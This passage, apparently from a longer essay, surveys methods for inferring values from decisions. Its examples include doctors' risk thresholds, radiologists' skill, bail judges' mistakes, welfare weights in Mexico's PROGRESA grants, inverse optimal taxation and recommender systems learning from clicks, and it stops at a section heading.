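
If 2% of patients have a risk between 9% and 10%, and another 2% have a risk between 10% and 11%, then 185 decisions are enough to estimate $c$ to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The ratio is then between about 8 and 10. If patients near the threshold were ten times rarer, the analyst would need ten times as many decisions. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no other method can reduce the number of decisions needed by more than a constant factor.

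The formula implies that clear cases are useless for inferring what an expert values. If every patient either certainly was or certainly wasn't having a heart attack, a doctor with a ratio of 2 and a doctor with a ratio of 200 would make identical decisions. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of a traveller who has tested negative for a dangerous disease on a perfectly accurate test. Nobody would quarantine this person, so we can't infer from the decision how anyone weighs freedom against public health. People who weigh them differently would disagree about whether to quarantine a traveller with some symptoms and no test result.

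Doctors also choose which tests to order and when to stop testing. Jarrett and van der Schaar (2020), in *Inverse Active Sensing*, extend the inference to these sequences of decisions. Their loss function has separate weights for a wrong diagnosis, for running out of time (for example, because the patient develops a complication) and for the expense of each test. The weights can differ by disease, so an analyst could check whether doctors care more about catching a lethal illness than a mild one with similar symptoms. To use the method, the analyst has to know how informative each test is and how likely each disease is to cause a complication during each test.

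### Experts who overlook evidence

Busy doctors don't use everything in a patient's record. Suppose a doctor looks at blood pressure and heart rate but ignores the ECG. In one group of patients with the same readings, 12% are having a heart attack, and the doctor treats the whole group, including some patients whose normal ECG puts their risk at 2%. In a group with different readings, 8% are having a heart attack, and the doctor sends the whole group home, including some patients whose ECG puts their risk at 40%. An analyst who calculates risk from the full record will find no risk threshold that fits these decisions.

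An analyst who knows that the doctor ignores the ECG can recalculate each risk from blood pressure and heart rate alone. The doctor then appears to switch somewhere between 8% and 12%, and the earlier method works with the same formula for the number of decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove this for any expert who picks the best rule from a restricted set that the analyst knows, provided that raising $c$ only turns decisions to act into decisions not to act.

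If the analyst doesn't know what the doctor ignores, the analyst has to try different sets of evidence and find one for which some threshold reproduces the decisions. The number of decisions needed then grows with $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the error takes about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. The analyst also has to assume that how easily a doctor using one set of evidence could pass for a doctor using another doesn't change too abruptly as $c$ changes. Laidlaw and Russell construct a case that breaks this condition, and there the analyst can't recover $c$.

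How well we can infer $c$ depends greatly on how the expert falls short. Laidlaw and Russell also considered a doctor whose expected cost is within some small margin of the lowest possible, with no restriction on how she falls short. Several values of $c$ remain possible for her even with unlimited data, although her failing sounds milder than ignoring the ECG. The doctor who ignores the ECG is easier to analyse because she still sets the best possible threshold for the evidence she uses, which many real doctors presumably don't do.

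### When a wrong belief looks like a value

Suppose a doctor thinks a missed heart attack is 4 times as bad as a false alarm. She should treat patients whose risk is at least 1/(1+4) = 20%. But she overestimates risk, and believes it is 20% when it is really 10%. So she starts treating at a true risk of 10%, and an analyst with accurate probabilities concludes that she thinks a missed heart attack is 9 times as bad as a false alarm.

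| | Threshold | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| What the doctor believes | 20% | 4 |
| What the analyst observes | 10% | 9 |

More decisions would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong number. If the hospital puts the 9 into its software, some patients would get the wrong recommendation. For a patient with a true risk of 15%, the doctor's own values give treatment an expected cost of 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 and sending the patient home an expected cost of 0.15 × 4 = 0.60. She would want the patient sent home if she knew the true risk, but software with a threshold of 10% would recommend treatment. Even with accurate predictions, the software would reproduce the mistake those predictions were supposed to correct.

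A doctor with accurate beliefs can cause the same problem. Someone who knows that a risk is 10% but weighs it as if it were 20% will also switch at 10%. Laidlaw and Russell assume that experts minimise expected cost, but acknowledge that people may not.

The hospital could separate the two explanations by collecting something besides decisions. It could ask the doctor to write down her estimate of each patient's risk before deciding, or show her accurate risks and see whether she starts treating at 20% instead of 10%. Old records rarely contain this information.

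The same ambiguity affects comparisons between groups of patients. Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating $c$ separately for patients with and without insurance, to see whether a doctor applies the same costs to both. If the thresholds differ, the doctor may give the groups different weight, but she may also have misjudged the risk in one of them. An analyst who assumes that she cares equally about both can attribute the whole difference to her beliefs. Most attempts to resolve the ambiguity depend on a similar assumption being correct.

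### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a person's behaviour alone cannot determine their costs. They model a person as a *reward function*, which scores what the person does and so plays the part of the costs, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The analyst sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. They prove this by choosing the planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward function.

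For the doctor who treats from 10%, the possible explanations include these:

- She wants nothing at all, and treats from 10% out of habit.
- She values following this exact rule for its own sake, and follows it perfectly.
- She wants heart attacks to go untreated, and is so confused that she always does what serves this aim worst.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these silly ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. A realistic account of the doctor has to spell out her values and her particular biases, while the first two explanations need only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines. The third is the realistic account with the sign of both halves reversed, so it is barely longer. The argument isn't fully rigorous, because program length depends on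 the programming language, and one could design a language that made the realistic account the shortest. They argue that no reasonable language would do so, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an analyst has to add *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that no amount of observation can supply. People make such assumptions all the time. For example, friends watching someone lose at chess agree that she wanted to win and blundered. Armstrong and Mindermann take such agreement as a sign that people share many of these assumptions.

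In practice, common sense rules out the strangest explanations of a doctor's decisions, such as wanting patients to die, but it doesn't rule out ordinary ones, such as overestimating risk by a factor of two. Researchers have tried various assumptions to deal with these ordinary explanations. Laidlaw and Russell assume that experts may overlook evidence but make the best of what they use. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) had software learn a person's biases along with their goals, which required either some tasks where the goal was already known or an assumption that the person was close to rational. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that even a slightly wrong assumption about how people choose can lead to a very wrong reward function. An analyst who picks a plausible assumption should therefore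 also check how much the inferred costs change under others.

### Radiologists who differ in skill

Doctors who see similar patients often make very different decisions. One possible explanation is that their values differ, and doctors who diagnose more may worry more about missing something. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) tested this explanation in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, using 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to US military veterans. After exclusions, their sample had about 4.7 million X-rays and 3,199 radiologists.

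The hospitals generally gave each X-ray to whichever radiologist was available, so the choice of radiologist was close to random among patients who arrived at the same hospital at similar times. Differences in results should therefore come from the radiologists, not their patients. Chan and colleagues counted a case as missed if a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis and received one within the next 10 days. Radiologists at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates diagnosed pneumonia in 8.9% of patients, and those at the 90th percentile in 12.3%. Miss rates ranged from 0.2% to 1.8%.

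Radiologists who diagnosed more patients with pneumonia also missed more cases. For every 100 extra patients diagnosed, about 29 more went home with undiagnosed pneumonia. If radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in how much they feared a miss, those who diagnosed more would miss fewer cases, because each extra diagnosis would either catch a case or leave the number of misses unchanged. The radiologists who diagnosed more must therefore have been worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

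An invented example shows why lower skill leads to more diagnoses. Two radiologists each see 1,000 similar patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia. Both think a miss is 7 times as bad as a false alarm, so both diagnose anyone whose risk of pneumonia is at least 1/8, or 12.5%.

| | Skilled radiologist | Less skilled radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays that look suspicious | 100 (90 with pneumonia) | 300 (75 with pneumonia) |
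| X-rays that look clear | 900 (10 with pneumonia) | 700 (25 with pneumonia) |
| Patients diagnosed | 100 | 300 |
| Cases missed | 10 | 25 |

A patient's risk is 90% when the skilled radiologist finds the X-ray suspicious and only 25% when the less skilled one does. Both figures are above the 12.5% threshold, so each radiologist diagnoses everyone in the top row. The less skilled radiologist diagnoses three times as many patients, even though the two have the same values.

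Suppose an analyst assumes that the two radiologists are equally skilled, and has a statistical model in which the 100th riskiest patient has a 30% chance of pneumonia and the 300th has a 5% chance. The analyst will take these as the radiologists' thresholds and infer cost ratios of about 2.3 and 19. Both ratios are wrong, and the radiologists do not disagree about the costs. Chan and colleagues note that earlier research on doctors had tended to hold either skill or preferences fixed in order to measure the other. One team assumed that doctors were equally skilled but had different thresholds, while another assumed that they had the same preferences but different skill.

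To estimate both at once, Chan and colleagues had to deal with missing data on false positives. A patient sent home with untreated pneumonia will usually get worse and come back, which reveals the mistake. But once a patient has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether they ever had pneumonia. This is the problem of *selective labels*, in which the truth is known only for cases decided one way. Random assignment helps because it gives every radiologist about the same share of patients with pneumonia. If that share is 5.1%, a radiologist who diagnoses pneumonia in 10% of patients and misses it in 1% must have correctly diagnosed 4.1%, so the other 5.9% were false positives.

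The 5.1% is an estimate from their statistical model (the data alone allow anything from 1.5% to 7.4%). It applies to the X-rays that remain after they set aside about a third in which pneumonia was never in question, such as those taken for a broken rib. The 5.1% affects how many false alarms each radiologist appears to cause, but not the finding that skill varies, which depends only on the rates of diagnoses and misses.

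In the model, each level of skill corresponds to a curve of achievable combinations of cases caught and false alarms. A radiologist's results correspond to a point on one of these curves, and the curve gives the radiologist's skill. The slope at that point is the number of extra false alarms the radiologist would cause by diagnosing enough additional patients to catch one more case. A radiologist who minimises expected cost diagnoses patients up to the point where this number equals the cost ratio.

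On average, the radiologists treated a missed case as 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, which implies a threshold of about 13%. The ratio ranged from 5.60 at the 10th percentile to 7.91 at the 90th, which implies thresholds from about 15% down to 11%. Ratios varied much more among the ten people who compared cancer classifiers in Ali and colleagues' study, from about 2 to 31. The comparison is loose because the illnesses differ and the estimation method pulls each radiologist's estimated ratio towards the average.

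In simulations by Chan and colleagues, giving all radiologists average skill would remove 39% of the variation in diagnosis rates and 78% of the variation in miss rates. Giving them all average preferences would remove 29% of the variation in diagnosis rates and have no significant effect on the variation in miss rates.

A health system that attributed the variation to radiologists' values might tell them all to use the same cut-off for how suspicious an X-ray has to look. In the simulations, even the best single cut-off made results worse because it led to more missed cases. Less skilled radiologists have good reason to be more cautious. Having two radiologists read each X-ray and pool what they saw would close as much as 35% of the gap between current results and perfect diagnosis.

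Chan and colleagues separate skill from preference, but they assume that radiologists know how skilled they are and set their thresholds accordingly. They point out that a radiologist who misjudges her own skill would produce the same data as one with different preferences. Someone who overrates her skill will usually diagnose too few patients, and will seem to care less about missed cases than she does. The 6.71 is the radiologists' cost ratio only if they judge their own skill correctly.

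### Judges and the defendants they detain

The problem of selective labels is starker in bail decisions. A court finds out whether a released defendant turns up for trial, but never whether a detained one would have. A judge who detains someone with a clean record may have misjudged the risk, or may have noticed something in the courtroom that nobody wrote down. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) sets out the assumptions an analyst needs to tell a mistake from a reasonable decision. The earlier section on outcomes gave the paper's main finding for New York. Its method also shows how far judges' decisions can reveal their beliefs as well as the costs they assign to errors.

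Without further assumptions, almost any pattern of decisions can be explained without supposing that the judge made mistakes. The costs the judge assigns to errors might vary with every detail of the defendant, so that each type of defendant has its own threshold. Or the judge's private information might be perfect, so that everyone detained would have missed court. Rambachan proves that an analyst has to limit both possibilities to detect mistakes.

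To limit the first, the analyst imposes an *exclusion restriction*, which assumes that some characteristics affect the judge's beliefs about risk but not the costs of the two mistakes. For example, the judge may be more lenient towards young defendants for their own sake, but care about past missed court dates only because they help to predict another one.

Comparing judges puts an upper limit on the share of detained defendants who would have missed court if released. New York assigns judges to cases more or less at random within each courtroom and shift, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants of a certain type, and 10 of those 90 miss court. Even if the 10 detained defendants would all have missed court, no more than 20 of the 100 would miss court if everyone were released. A strict judge releases 60 out of 100 similar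 defendants, and 6 miss court. If the same limit of 20 applies, at most 14 of the 40 she detained (35%) would have missed court.

Suppose the strict judge also released some defendants of the same race and age but with worse records, and 45% of them missed court. If she detains everyone above some level of risk, that threshold must be at least 45%, because some of the people she released had a risk at least that high. But she also detained a group whose average risk was at most 35%, so her threshold can't be above 35%. No single threshold fits both decisions, whatever she learned about the defendants' risk in the courtroom. She could have detained fewer people and had fewer missed court dates by releasing some of the lower-risk group and detaining some of the higher-risk one. Rambachan calls this a systematic prediction mistake.

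If the released group had missed court only 30% of the time, there would be no contradiction. Her threshold could be anywhere from 30% to 35%, so she treats one missed court date as between 1.9 and 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary detention. In inverse decision theory, enough decisions narrow the ratio to a single value, but here a range may remain however many cases the analyst collects, because nobody can observe what the detained defendants would have done if released.

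The 2022 version of the paper applies this test to the 25 busiest judges in New York between 2008 and 2013, each with at least 5,000 cases. Matching defendants exactly on their recorded details would leave about four cases for each combination of details, so Rambachan used machine learning to sort defendants into ten levels of predicted risk and looked for contradictions between the levels.

| Characteristics that may affect the judge's costs | Judges who make systematic mistakes (at least) |
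|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Race | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 32% |

These figures are cautious because they are corrected for the risk of false findings when testing many judges. Without the correction, they would be between 48% and 56%. In principle, letting more characteristics affect the costs should make mistakes harder to prove, so the rise to 32% in the last row probably comes from the different way of grouping defendants. With only 25 judges, the difference between 24% and 32% is two judges.

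The judges who failed the test treated the riskiest and safest defendants as more alike than they were, and their largest errors all involved people in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk. Rambachan found that letting an algorithm decide only the cases at these extremes never did worse than the judges and improved the worst-case result by up to 20%. Letting it decide every case made the worst-case result as much as 25% worse under some assumptions about the cost of detention, perhaps because these judges knew useful things about the defendants in the middle that weren't in the data.

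This argument depends heavily on the exclusion restriction, which the data can't confirm. Race is an example of why the choice of restriction matters. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York to the unequal impact of judges' decisions. Their measure includes unequal treatment from any source, so it could reflect hostility, mistaken beliefs or both. Rambachan's test allows judges' error costs to differ between Black and white defendants, and still finds mistakes that such costs can't explain.

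A judge who passes the test can still be wrong about risk, because the test detects judges who rank defendants in the wrong order, and a judge who overestimates everyone's risk can still rank them correctly. Suppose she thinks a missed court date and an unnecessary detention are equally bad, so she intends to detain anyone with a risk of at least 50%, but she mistakes a 33% risk for 50%. She will consistently detain everyone with a risk of 33% or more, and the analyst will conclude that she considers a missed court date twice as bad as an unnecessary detention. As with the doctor who took 10% for 20%, nobody could detect the mistake unless she stated her beliefs about risk.

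## Inferring the values behind an allocation policy

A welfare agency with a fixed budget has to decide which families to help first, whereas a judge can release as many defendants as seems safe. The order the agency chooses may show its *welfare weights*, which are how much it counts a unit of benefit to one person relative to the same benefit to another. An agency that weighted everyone equally would rank families only by how much each stood to gain.

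Suppose a grant is worth 10 to a family in group A and 4 to a family in group B, and the agency helps group A first. The agency may favour group A, or it may be sending the money where it does the most good. If the welfare weights are $w_A$ and $w_B$, this order is consistent with any weights that satisfy $10w_A > 4w_B$, so the weight on A can be anything above 0.4 times the weight on B. The agency might count A's welfare twice as much as B's, the same, or half as much. If it had put group B first, the weight on B would have to be more than 2.5 times the weight on A. We can therefore infer more about the weights when an agency's ranking departs from the order of benefits.

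### Working back from a ranking

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, narrow down the weights by using differences in benefit between families that the agency presumably weights the same. Suppose the gains in group B depend on household members' ages, which the agency doesn't care about for their own sake. If the agency ranks a group A family that gains 10 above a group B family that gains 8, but below a group B family that gains 12, then $10w_A$ is between $8w_B$ and $12w_B$, so the weight on A is between 0.8 and 1.2 times the weight on B.

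With several outcomes and many characteristics, the value of helping household $i$ becomes

$$\Delta S_i = w(x_i)\Big(\sum_j b_j\,\Delta v_{ij} + a\Big).$$

Here $\Delta v_{ij}$ is the household's gain in outcome $j$, such as consumption or child health, and $b_j$ is the weight on that outcome. The constant $a$ is the value of giving the household a grant, regardless of its effects. The welfare weight $w$ depends on the household's characteristics $x_i$. Households with a higher $\Delta S_i$ should come first, apart from random errors, which cover both the agency's mistakes and the analyst's poor measurements.

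The analyst first estimates each household's gains, ideally from a randomised trial, and then searches for the values of $w$, $b$ and $a$ that make the observed ranking most probable. The second step uses the logit formula from choice surveys and treats the ranking as a series of choices, in which the agency picks one household from the whole list, then another from those left, and so on. If three households have values of 2, 1 and 0, the first comes top with probability 0.67 and the second then beats the third with probability 0.73, so the probability of that order is about 0.49.

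This works only if some characteristic affects a household's gains but not its welfare weight. Otherwise, an analyst could ignore the gains, give each type of household a weight that matches its place in the ranking, and fit the data as well as any other explanation. In the example above, the agency might have put the family that gains 12 ahead of the one that gains 8 because it prefers households with that mix of ages. Björkegren and colleagues therefore need this assumption, called an exclusion restriction, as Rambachan did for judges. An analyst who can't defend one can still assume some of the values and infer the rest, for example by setting all welfare weights equal and working out which outcome weights would fit the ranking.

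### Mexico's cash grants

The Mexican government launched PROGRESA in 1997 to give poor households cash, on average 197 pesos (about $20) a month. Families had to visit a doctor regularly, send their children to school, or both, and about 99% met the conditions. Within poor communities, a poverty score determined who was eligible. Officials used income per person to classify households as poor or not, then built a formula to predict that classification from details such as housing materials, occupation and whether the family spoke an indigenous language. Community meetings reviewed the resulting lists and changed the status of a few households.

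The programme started in 320 randomly chosen villages in 1998 and in 186 others in 2000. Björkegren and colleagues compare the two groups and estimate that the grants raised the average eligible household's consumption by about 16%. Young children had about 0.17 fewer sick days each, and school attendance hardly changed. Indigenous households gained the most, mainly in consumption.

The researchers then inferred the weights from the ranking of 7,767 households with children. They assumed, as an exclusion restriction, that the detailed make-up of a household, such as how many women aged 20 to 34 lived there, could affect its gains but not its welfare weight. Each figure in the table is a multiplier (the paper gives the logarithms), so 1 means the characteristic makes no difference. The first column ignores differences in gains, and the second accounts for them. Brackets contain 95% confidence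 intervals.

| | Priority in the ranking | Implied welfare weight |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous household | 1.83 (1.79–1.89) | 0.84 (0.80–0.96) |
| Twice the income | 0.85 (0.84–0.86) | 0.88 (0.85–0.91) |
| One more household member | 1.12 (1.12–1.13) | 1.11 (1.09–1.13) |
| Household head ten years older | 0.82 (0.81–0.84) | 0.85 (0.81–0.90) |
| Household head finished middle school | 0.37 (0.28–0.43) | 0.48 (0.39–0.61) |

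Being indigenous raised a household's priority by 83%, but the implied weight on its welfare was 16% lower than for a similar non-indigenous household. Indigenous households gained so much more from the grants that a rule with equal weights would have ranked them even higher. The two columns mostly agree for the other characteristics. Poorer, larger and less educated households ranked higher than their gains alone would explain.

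The finding that indigenous households had a lower weight is less certain than its interval suggests. The main estimates measure consumption in logarithms, so a rise from 100 to 120 pesos counts as much as one from 200 to 240. The weight on indigenous households was higher than that on others when the researchers counted every peso equally, and also when they used only the list of who was eligible, without the full ranking. In both cases, the extra weight was much smaller, relative to the weights on other characteristics, than the ranking alone would suggest. The data therefore give good reason to doubt that the rule strongly favoured indigenous households, but weaker reason to think it gave their welfare less weight.

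### Whose view of a good purchase

The weights on outcomes have a different meaning because families choose how to spend the money. A family that spends as it thinks best has already weighed food against everything else, so an extra peso is worth about the same to the family however it is spent. An agency with the same priorities would care how much the grant eased the family's budget, but not separately about how much went on food. In the model, a nonzero weight on such an outcome means that the policy places more or less value on it than the family does, which economists call *paternalism*.

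The estimated weight on the logarithm of consumption is 6.07 (interval 4.04 to 7.19), with the value of receiving a grant at all set to 1. By this measure, apart from its effects, a grant to a household is worth as much as raising consumption by about 23 pesos per person per month. The weights on a missed school day, −0.48 (−1.33 to −0.03), and a child's sick day, −0.05 (−0.52 to 0.56), are too imprecise to say much about. A weight of zero would mean only that officials and parents agreed, so these estimates also don't show that officials cared little about schooling or health.

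Together, the estimates are strong evidence that the values implied by the policy differed from those of families. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, suggests that officials may have worried that parents spent too little on their children. Officials may then have steered grants to households that would spend the money instead of saving it.

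Another explanation is that officials cared about need. The model assumes that the budget relief from a grant is equally valuable to every household. If money matters more to the neediest families, and they also spend more of the grant on consumption, a ranking by need will look like a ranking by effect on consumption. Björkegren and colleagues warn about a similar problem with forms of need that the records don't capture. Their model also assumes that any effects they didn't measure, such as on a family's long-term investments, were zero or had no value under the policy. This assumption carries the same kind of risk as omitted payoff bias in the comparison of judges with algorithms.

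### What Mexicans said they wanted

In 2023 the researchers surveyed 429 Mexican residents recruited through an online panel. Respondents first picked the characteristics they thought the government should consider when giving out cash. They then chose repeatedly between giving one sum to one household and a different sum to another. The two households differed in one characteristic, such as income, and the sums changed until the respondent switched households. Someone who found 100 pesos for an indigenous household as good as 107 pesos for a similar non-indigenous household would place a weight of 1.07 on being indigenous.

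The table compares the median answers with the weights implied by the original poverty score and by the score that replaced it in 2003.

| | Original score | 2003 score | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous household | 0.84 | 1.06 (1.01–1.22) | 1.07 (1.06–1.07) |
| Twice the income | 0.88 | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) | 0.95 (0.83–1.09) |
| One more household member | 1.11 | 1.09 (1.08–1.10) | 1.02 (0.98–1.05) |
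| Household head ten years older | 0.85 | 0.99 (0.96–1.02) | 1.04 (1.02–1.05) |
| Household head finished middle school | 0.48 | 0.66 (0.56–0.74) | 0.94 (0.91–0.97) |

Björkegren and colleagues call the residents' weights similar to those of the original policy, which seems to overstate the agreement. The two sets of weights agree in direction on income, household size and education, but not on indigenous status and age. Their 95% intervals overlap only for income, where the residents' interval is so wide that it is consistent with no preference for poorer households. The original score implies less than half the usual weight for a household whose head finished middle school, whereas residents would reduce the weight by only 6%. The 2003 score is closer than the original to the residents' answers on all five characteristics.

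The survey also asked how a household would choose between cash and better health or schooling for its children, and how much society should value those outcomes relative to how much the household does. Respondents put more value on children's health than they expected parents to, and more than the original policy implied. They also tended to agree with paternalistic statements, such as that the government should support children directly. But the survey couldn't measure the overall size of the outcome weights, so the researchers scaled them to match the policy's. The comparison can therefore show whether residents care more about health relative to consumption, but not whether they are more paternalistic overall.

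VoxDev describes the original policy as close to one based on residents' values because the two would produce similar average outcomes. Under the residents' weights, average consumption would be about 1.4% higher, and children would miss 0.162 days of school a month instead of 0.169. But nothing the researchers tried changed these averages much. Even rankings designed to improve only consumption, only health or only schooling changed average consumption by less than 2%. Two policies can therefore produce similar average outcomes even if they reflect very different values.

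The survey is a weak check on the inference method. It took place more than twenty years after the officials wrote the rule, and the respondents had no part in writing it. People on an online panel probably also differ from those in the poor villages where the programme began. Even an exact match between their answers and the inferred weights might have been a coincidence, and a mismatch could just mean that officials and the public disagreed. Asking officials for their own weights before showing them any estimates would be a stronger test. The survey is better evidence on whether the policy suits the public, though, as is usual in surveys, respondents had nothing at stake.

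### Taxes as evidence of values

Economists inferred welfare weights from taxes well before they inferred them from cash grants. In optimal tax theory, they start with a set of weights and calculate the best tax rates, given how much people change their work when taxes change. In the *inverse optimum* approach, they start with the actual rates and calculate which weights would make those rates the best choice. Ehtisham Ahmad and Nicholas Stern did this for taxes on goods in India in 1984, and others later adapted the approach to income tax.

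Suppose a government could raise taxes slightly on the rich and give the revenue to the poor. The rise would cost the rich 1 euro but bring in only 80 cents, because they would work less. If the government thinks its current rates are right, a euro lost by the rich must matter as much to it as 80 cents gained by the poor. It therefore puts 0.8 times as much weight on a euro for the rich as on a euro for the poor. For the United States, tax returns from 2012 imply that the weight on the poor is about 1.5 to 2 times the weight on the rich.

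François Bourguignon and Amedeo Spadaro applied this reasoning to France in *Tax-benefit revealed social preferences* (2012). Under some plausible assumptions about how people respond to taxes, they found a negative weight on the richest taxpayers. The weight is negative when a tax rise would discourage so much work that revenue would fall. If the rise cost the rich 1 euro and the government 10 cents, the implied weight on the rich would be −0.1. Cutting the tax would then leave the rich better off and raise more money for everyone else. French officials probably expected high taxes to discourage less work than the economists assumed, rather than wanting to make the rich worse off even at the public's expense. If so, their mistaken belief would look like an unusual value, as with the doctor who overestimates risk.

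These studies mostly deal with one characteristic, income, and one outcome, the money people have left after tax. Björkegren and colleagues extend the approach to policies that use several characteristics and affect several outcomes. Analysts can apply the same reasoning to the allocation of donor lungs or university places if they can estimate how much each person would benefit.

### Policies that nobody designed as a whole

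Many policies are compromises between people who want different things, and some features of a policy are unintended, so it may be a mistake to look for a single set of values behind a policy. For example, officials built PROGRESA's score to predict low income. The score presumably gave indigenous households higher priority because they tended to be poor, without anyone having to decide how much an indigenous family's welfare should count.

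Those officials also wrote the original rule before the trial had measured anyone's gains. If they expected every household to gain equally, the first column of the PROGRESA table would be the better guide to their values, and it shows a strong preference for indigenous households. The second column combines the officials' ranking with facts they didn't have.

Björkegren and colleagues accept that the implied weights may differ from what policymakers wanted, especially if policymakers were wrong about the benefits. They describe the weights as values *consistent with* the policy, and say the method also applies when several parties negotiated the outcome. They mainly propose using it for audits, in which officials or critics compare the implied weights with the values the policy is supposed to serve. Officials can then change the policy if they dislike the weights.

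For auditing, this is a good answer to the objection. An indigenous family that loses its place to a family with less to gain is just as badly off whether or not anyone intended it. The 2003 revision also shows that a policy's implied weights can change without anyone clearly choosing to change them. When the government gave older and smaller households more priority, the implied weight on indigenous households rose from below the weight on other households to above it. The government may have changed its mind about indigenous families, or the shift may equally have been a side effect of the new formula. An audit could have alerted officials to the shift in either case.

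To find out whether an agency has settled values, an analyst could apply the method to several of its programmes and test whether the weights agree. With only one programme, the method will produce a set of weights even if the agency was inconsistent, because the model treats departures from those weights as random error.

Audits can also show people what their own priorities would involve. Someone who says the grants should only keep children in school may be surprised by the resulting ranking. The researchers estimate that it would put richer and smaller households first and reduce missed school days from 0.169 to 0.146 per child a month. Officials can run this kind of calculation on a proposed rule before adopting it if they have a pilot study or other evidence about who benefits.

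VoxDev suggests that campaigners could run audits without the government's permission, for example on a plan to distribute vaccines, and present the results at a public hearing. They would still need good evidence on how benefits differ between people, and the most reliable source is usually a randomised trial, which few campaign groups can afford. The auditor also has to choose which characteristics the weights can depend on. If officials are biased against an ethnic group but the auditor leaves ethnicity out, the bias may show up as a preference for people with higher incomes. Björkegren and colleagues advise including the characteristics that ought to matter and any that might reveal bias.

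The objection is stronger when someone wants to reuse the inferred weights. If the Mexican government put the weights inferred from the original score into new software, the software would give 16% less weight to a gain for an indigenous family than to the same gain for another family. Residents say they want the opposite, and the officials who wrote the score may never have wanted indigenous families to count for less.

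## Inferring what users want from clicks and feedback

An agency that reuses inferred weights can repeat an unintended mistake. Recommender systems, which choose what people see on apps such as TikTok and Facebook, also reuse inferred values. They continually estimate what users like from their behavior and use those estimates to decide what to show next.

### From a click to a score

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe how this works on one of China's largest short-video apps. When someone opens the app, the software narrows billions of videos down to a few million candidates. For each one, it predicts how long the person would watch and how likely they are to like or share it. It then combines the predictions into a score,

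$$\text{score} = w_1 \times \text{predicted watch time} + w_2 \times \text{chance of a like} + w_3 \times \text{chance of a share} + \dots,$$

and sends the 10 to 20 videos with the highest scores. The viewer's reactions become data for the next round of predictions.

The weights act as a cost matrix. If $w_1$ is 1 per minute and $w_3$ is 5, a share that is certain to happen counts as much as five minutes of watching. The company sets the weights to suit its business goals. The formula has no penalty for videos that people watch to the end and then regret watching.

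Other recommenders use reinforcement learning, with users' reactions as the reward. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares two sources of reward for such a system. Watch time rose by 0.54% with rewards from a separate model and by 0.61% with rewards from users' actual reactions. One reason the report gives for preferring users' reactions is that they "directly reflect real user preferences". Economists call the assumption that people's behavior reflects their preferences *revealed preference*.

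The reactions also depend on what the system shows. In 2022, the Chinese app ran a campaign against late-night use, and 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the app added a small bonus to these videos' scores for a random tenth of its users, until each user had received one of the videos. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the bonus, and total use was 2.18% higher. Use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

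Luo and colleagues argue that the app had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have watched. Because it rarely showed these people celebrities, it collected little data that could have revealed the error. The campaign supplied that data, and the system then recommended more celebrity content. The researchers describe this as correcting an error about users' preferences, but their main outcomes are all measures of use, so they can't show whether people were glad to be watching the videos.

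Noise in the data causes a different problem, even if reactions reflect preferences on average. Suppose 10% of users prefer opera, the rest prefer pop, and the system's signal of a person's taste is right 80% of the time. Among 1,000 users, 80 opera lovers and 180 pop lovers will look like opera lovers. Someone who looks like an opera lover therefore has a 69% chance of preferring pop, so the system satisfies the most people by recommending pop to everyone. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) shows that when errors follow a normal distribution, the minority's share of recommendations tends to shrink as the noise grows. The minority can do better if its tastes are easier to detect than the majority's.

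### The inversion problem

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a smart pantry that orders food according to what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos, so they have always bought only a few small bags. Because the pantry records that every bag gets eaten, it orders more and larger bags. It predicts very well what the owner will eat, but it fails at its purpose of learning what the owner wants.

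An *inversion problem* arises when the goal depends on a mental state, such as a preference, that the analyst has to infer from data on behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to sonar. A submarine's crew can calculate distance from the time an echo takes to return only because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. Inferring preferences from clicks likewise requires a theory of how preferences lead to clicks, which more data won't supply even though it will improve predictions of clicks.

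The same problem affects software that learns from experts. Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists may make as many as 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A program that learns to predict their diagnoses will also learn from the ones they made when tired. Its developers usually can't correct for this, because they haven't recorded how long each radiologist had been working.

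The paper also describes an audit of Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues that gives some evidence of the problem. The feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower for American users, and posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users in India, even after the researchers accounted for how interested users were in the posts. Yet users said they valued both groups' posts about equally. The researchers didn't find this pattern in Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully than posts they scroll past. Time pressure also seemed to increase people's bias in a laboratory experiment.

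### When longer sessions leave people worse off

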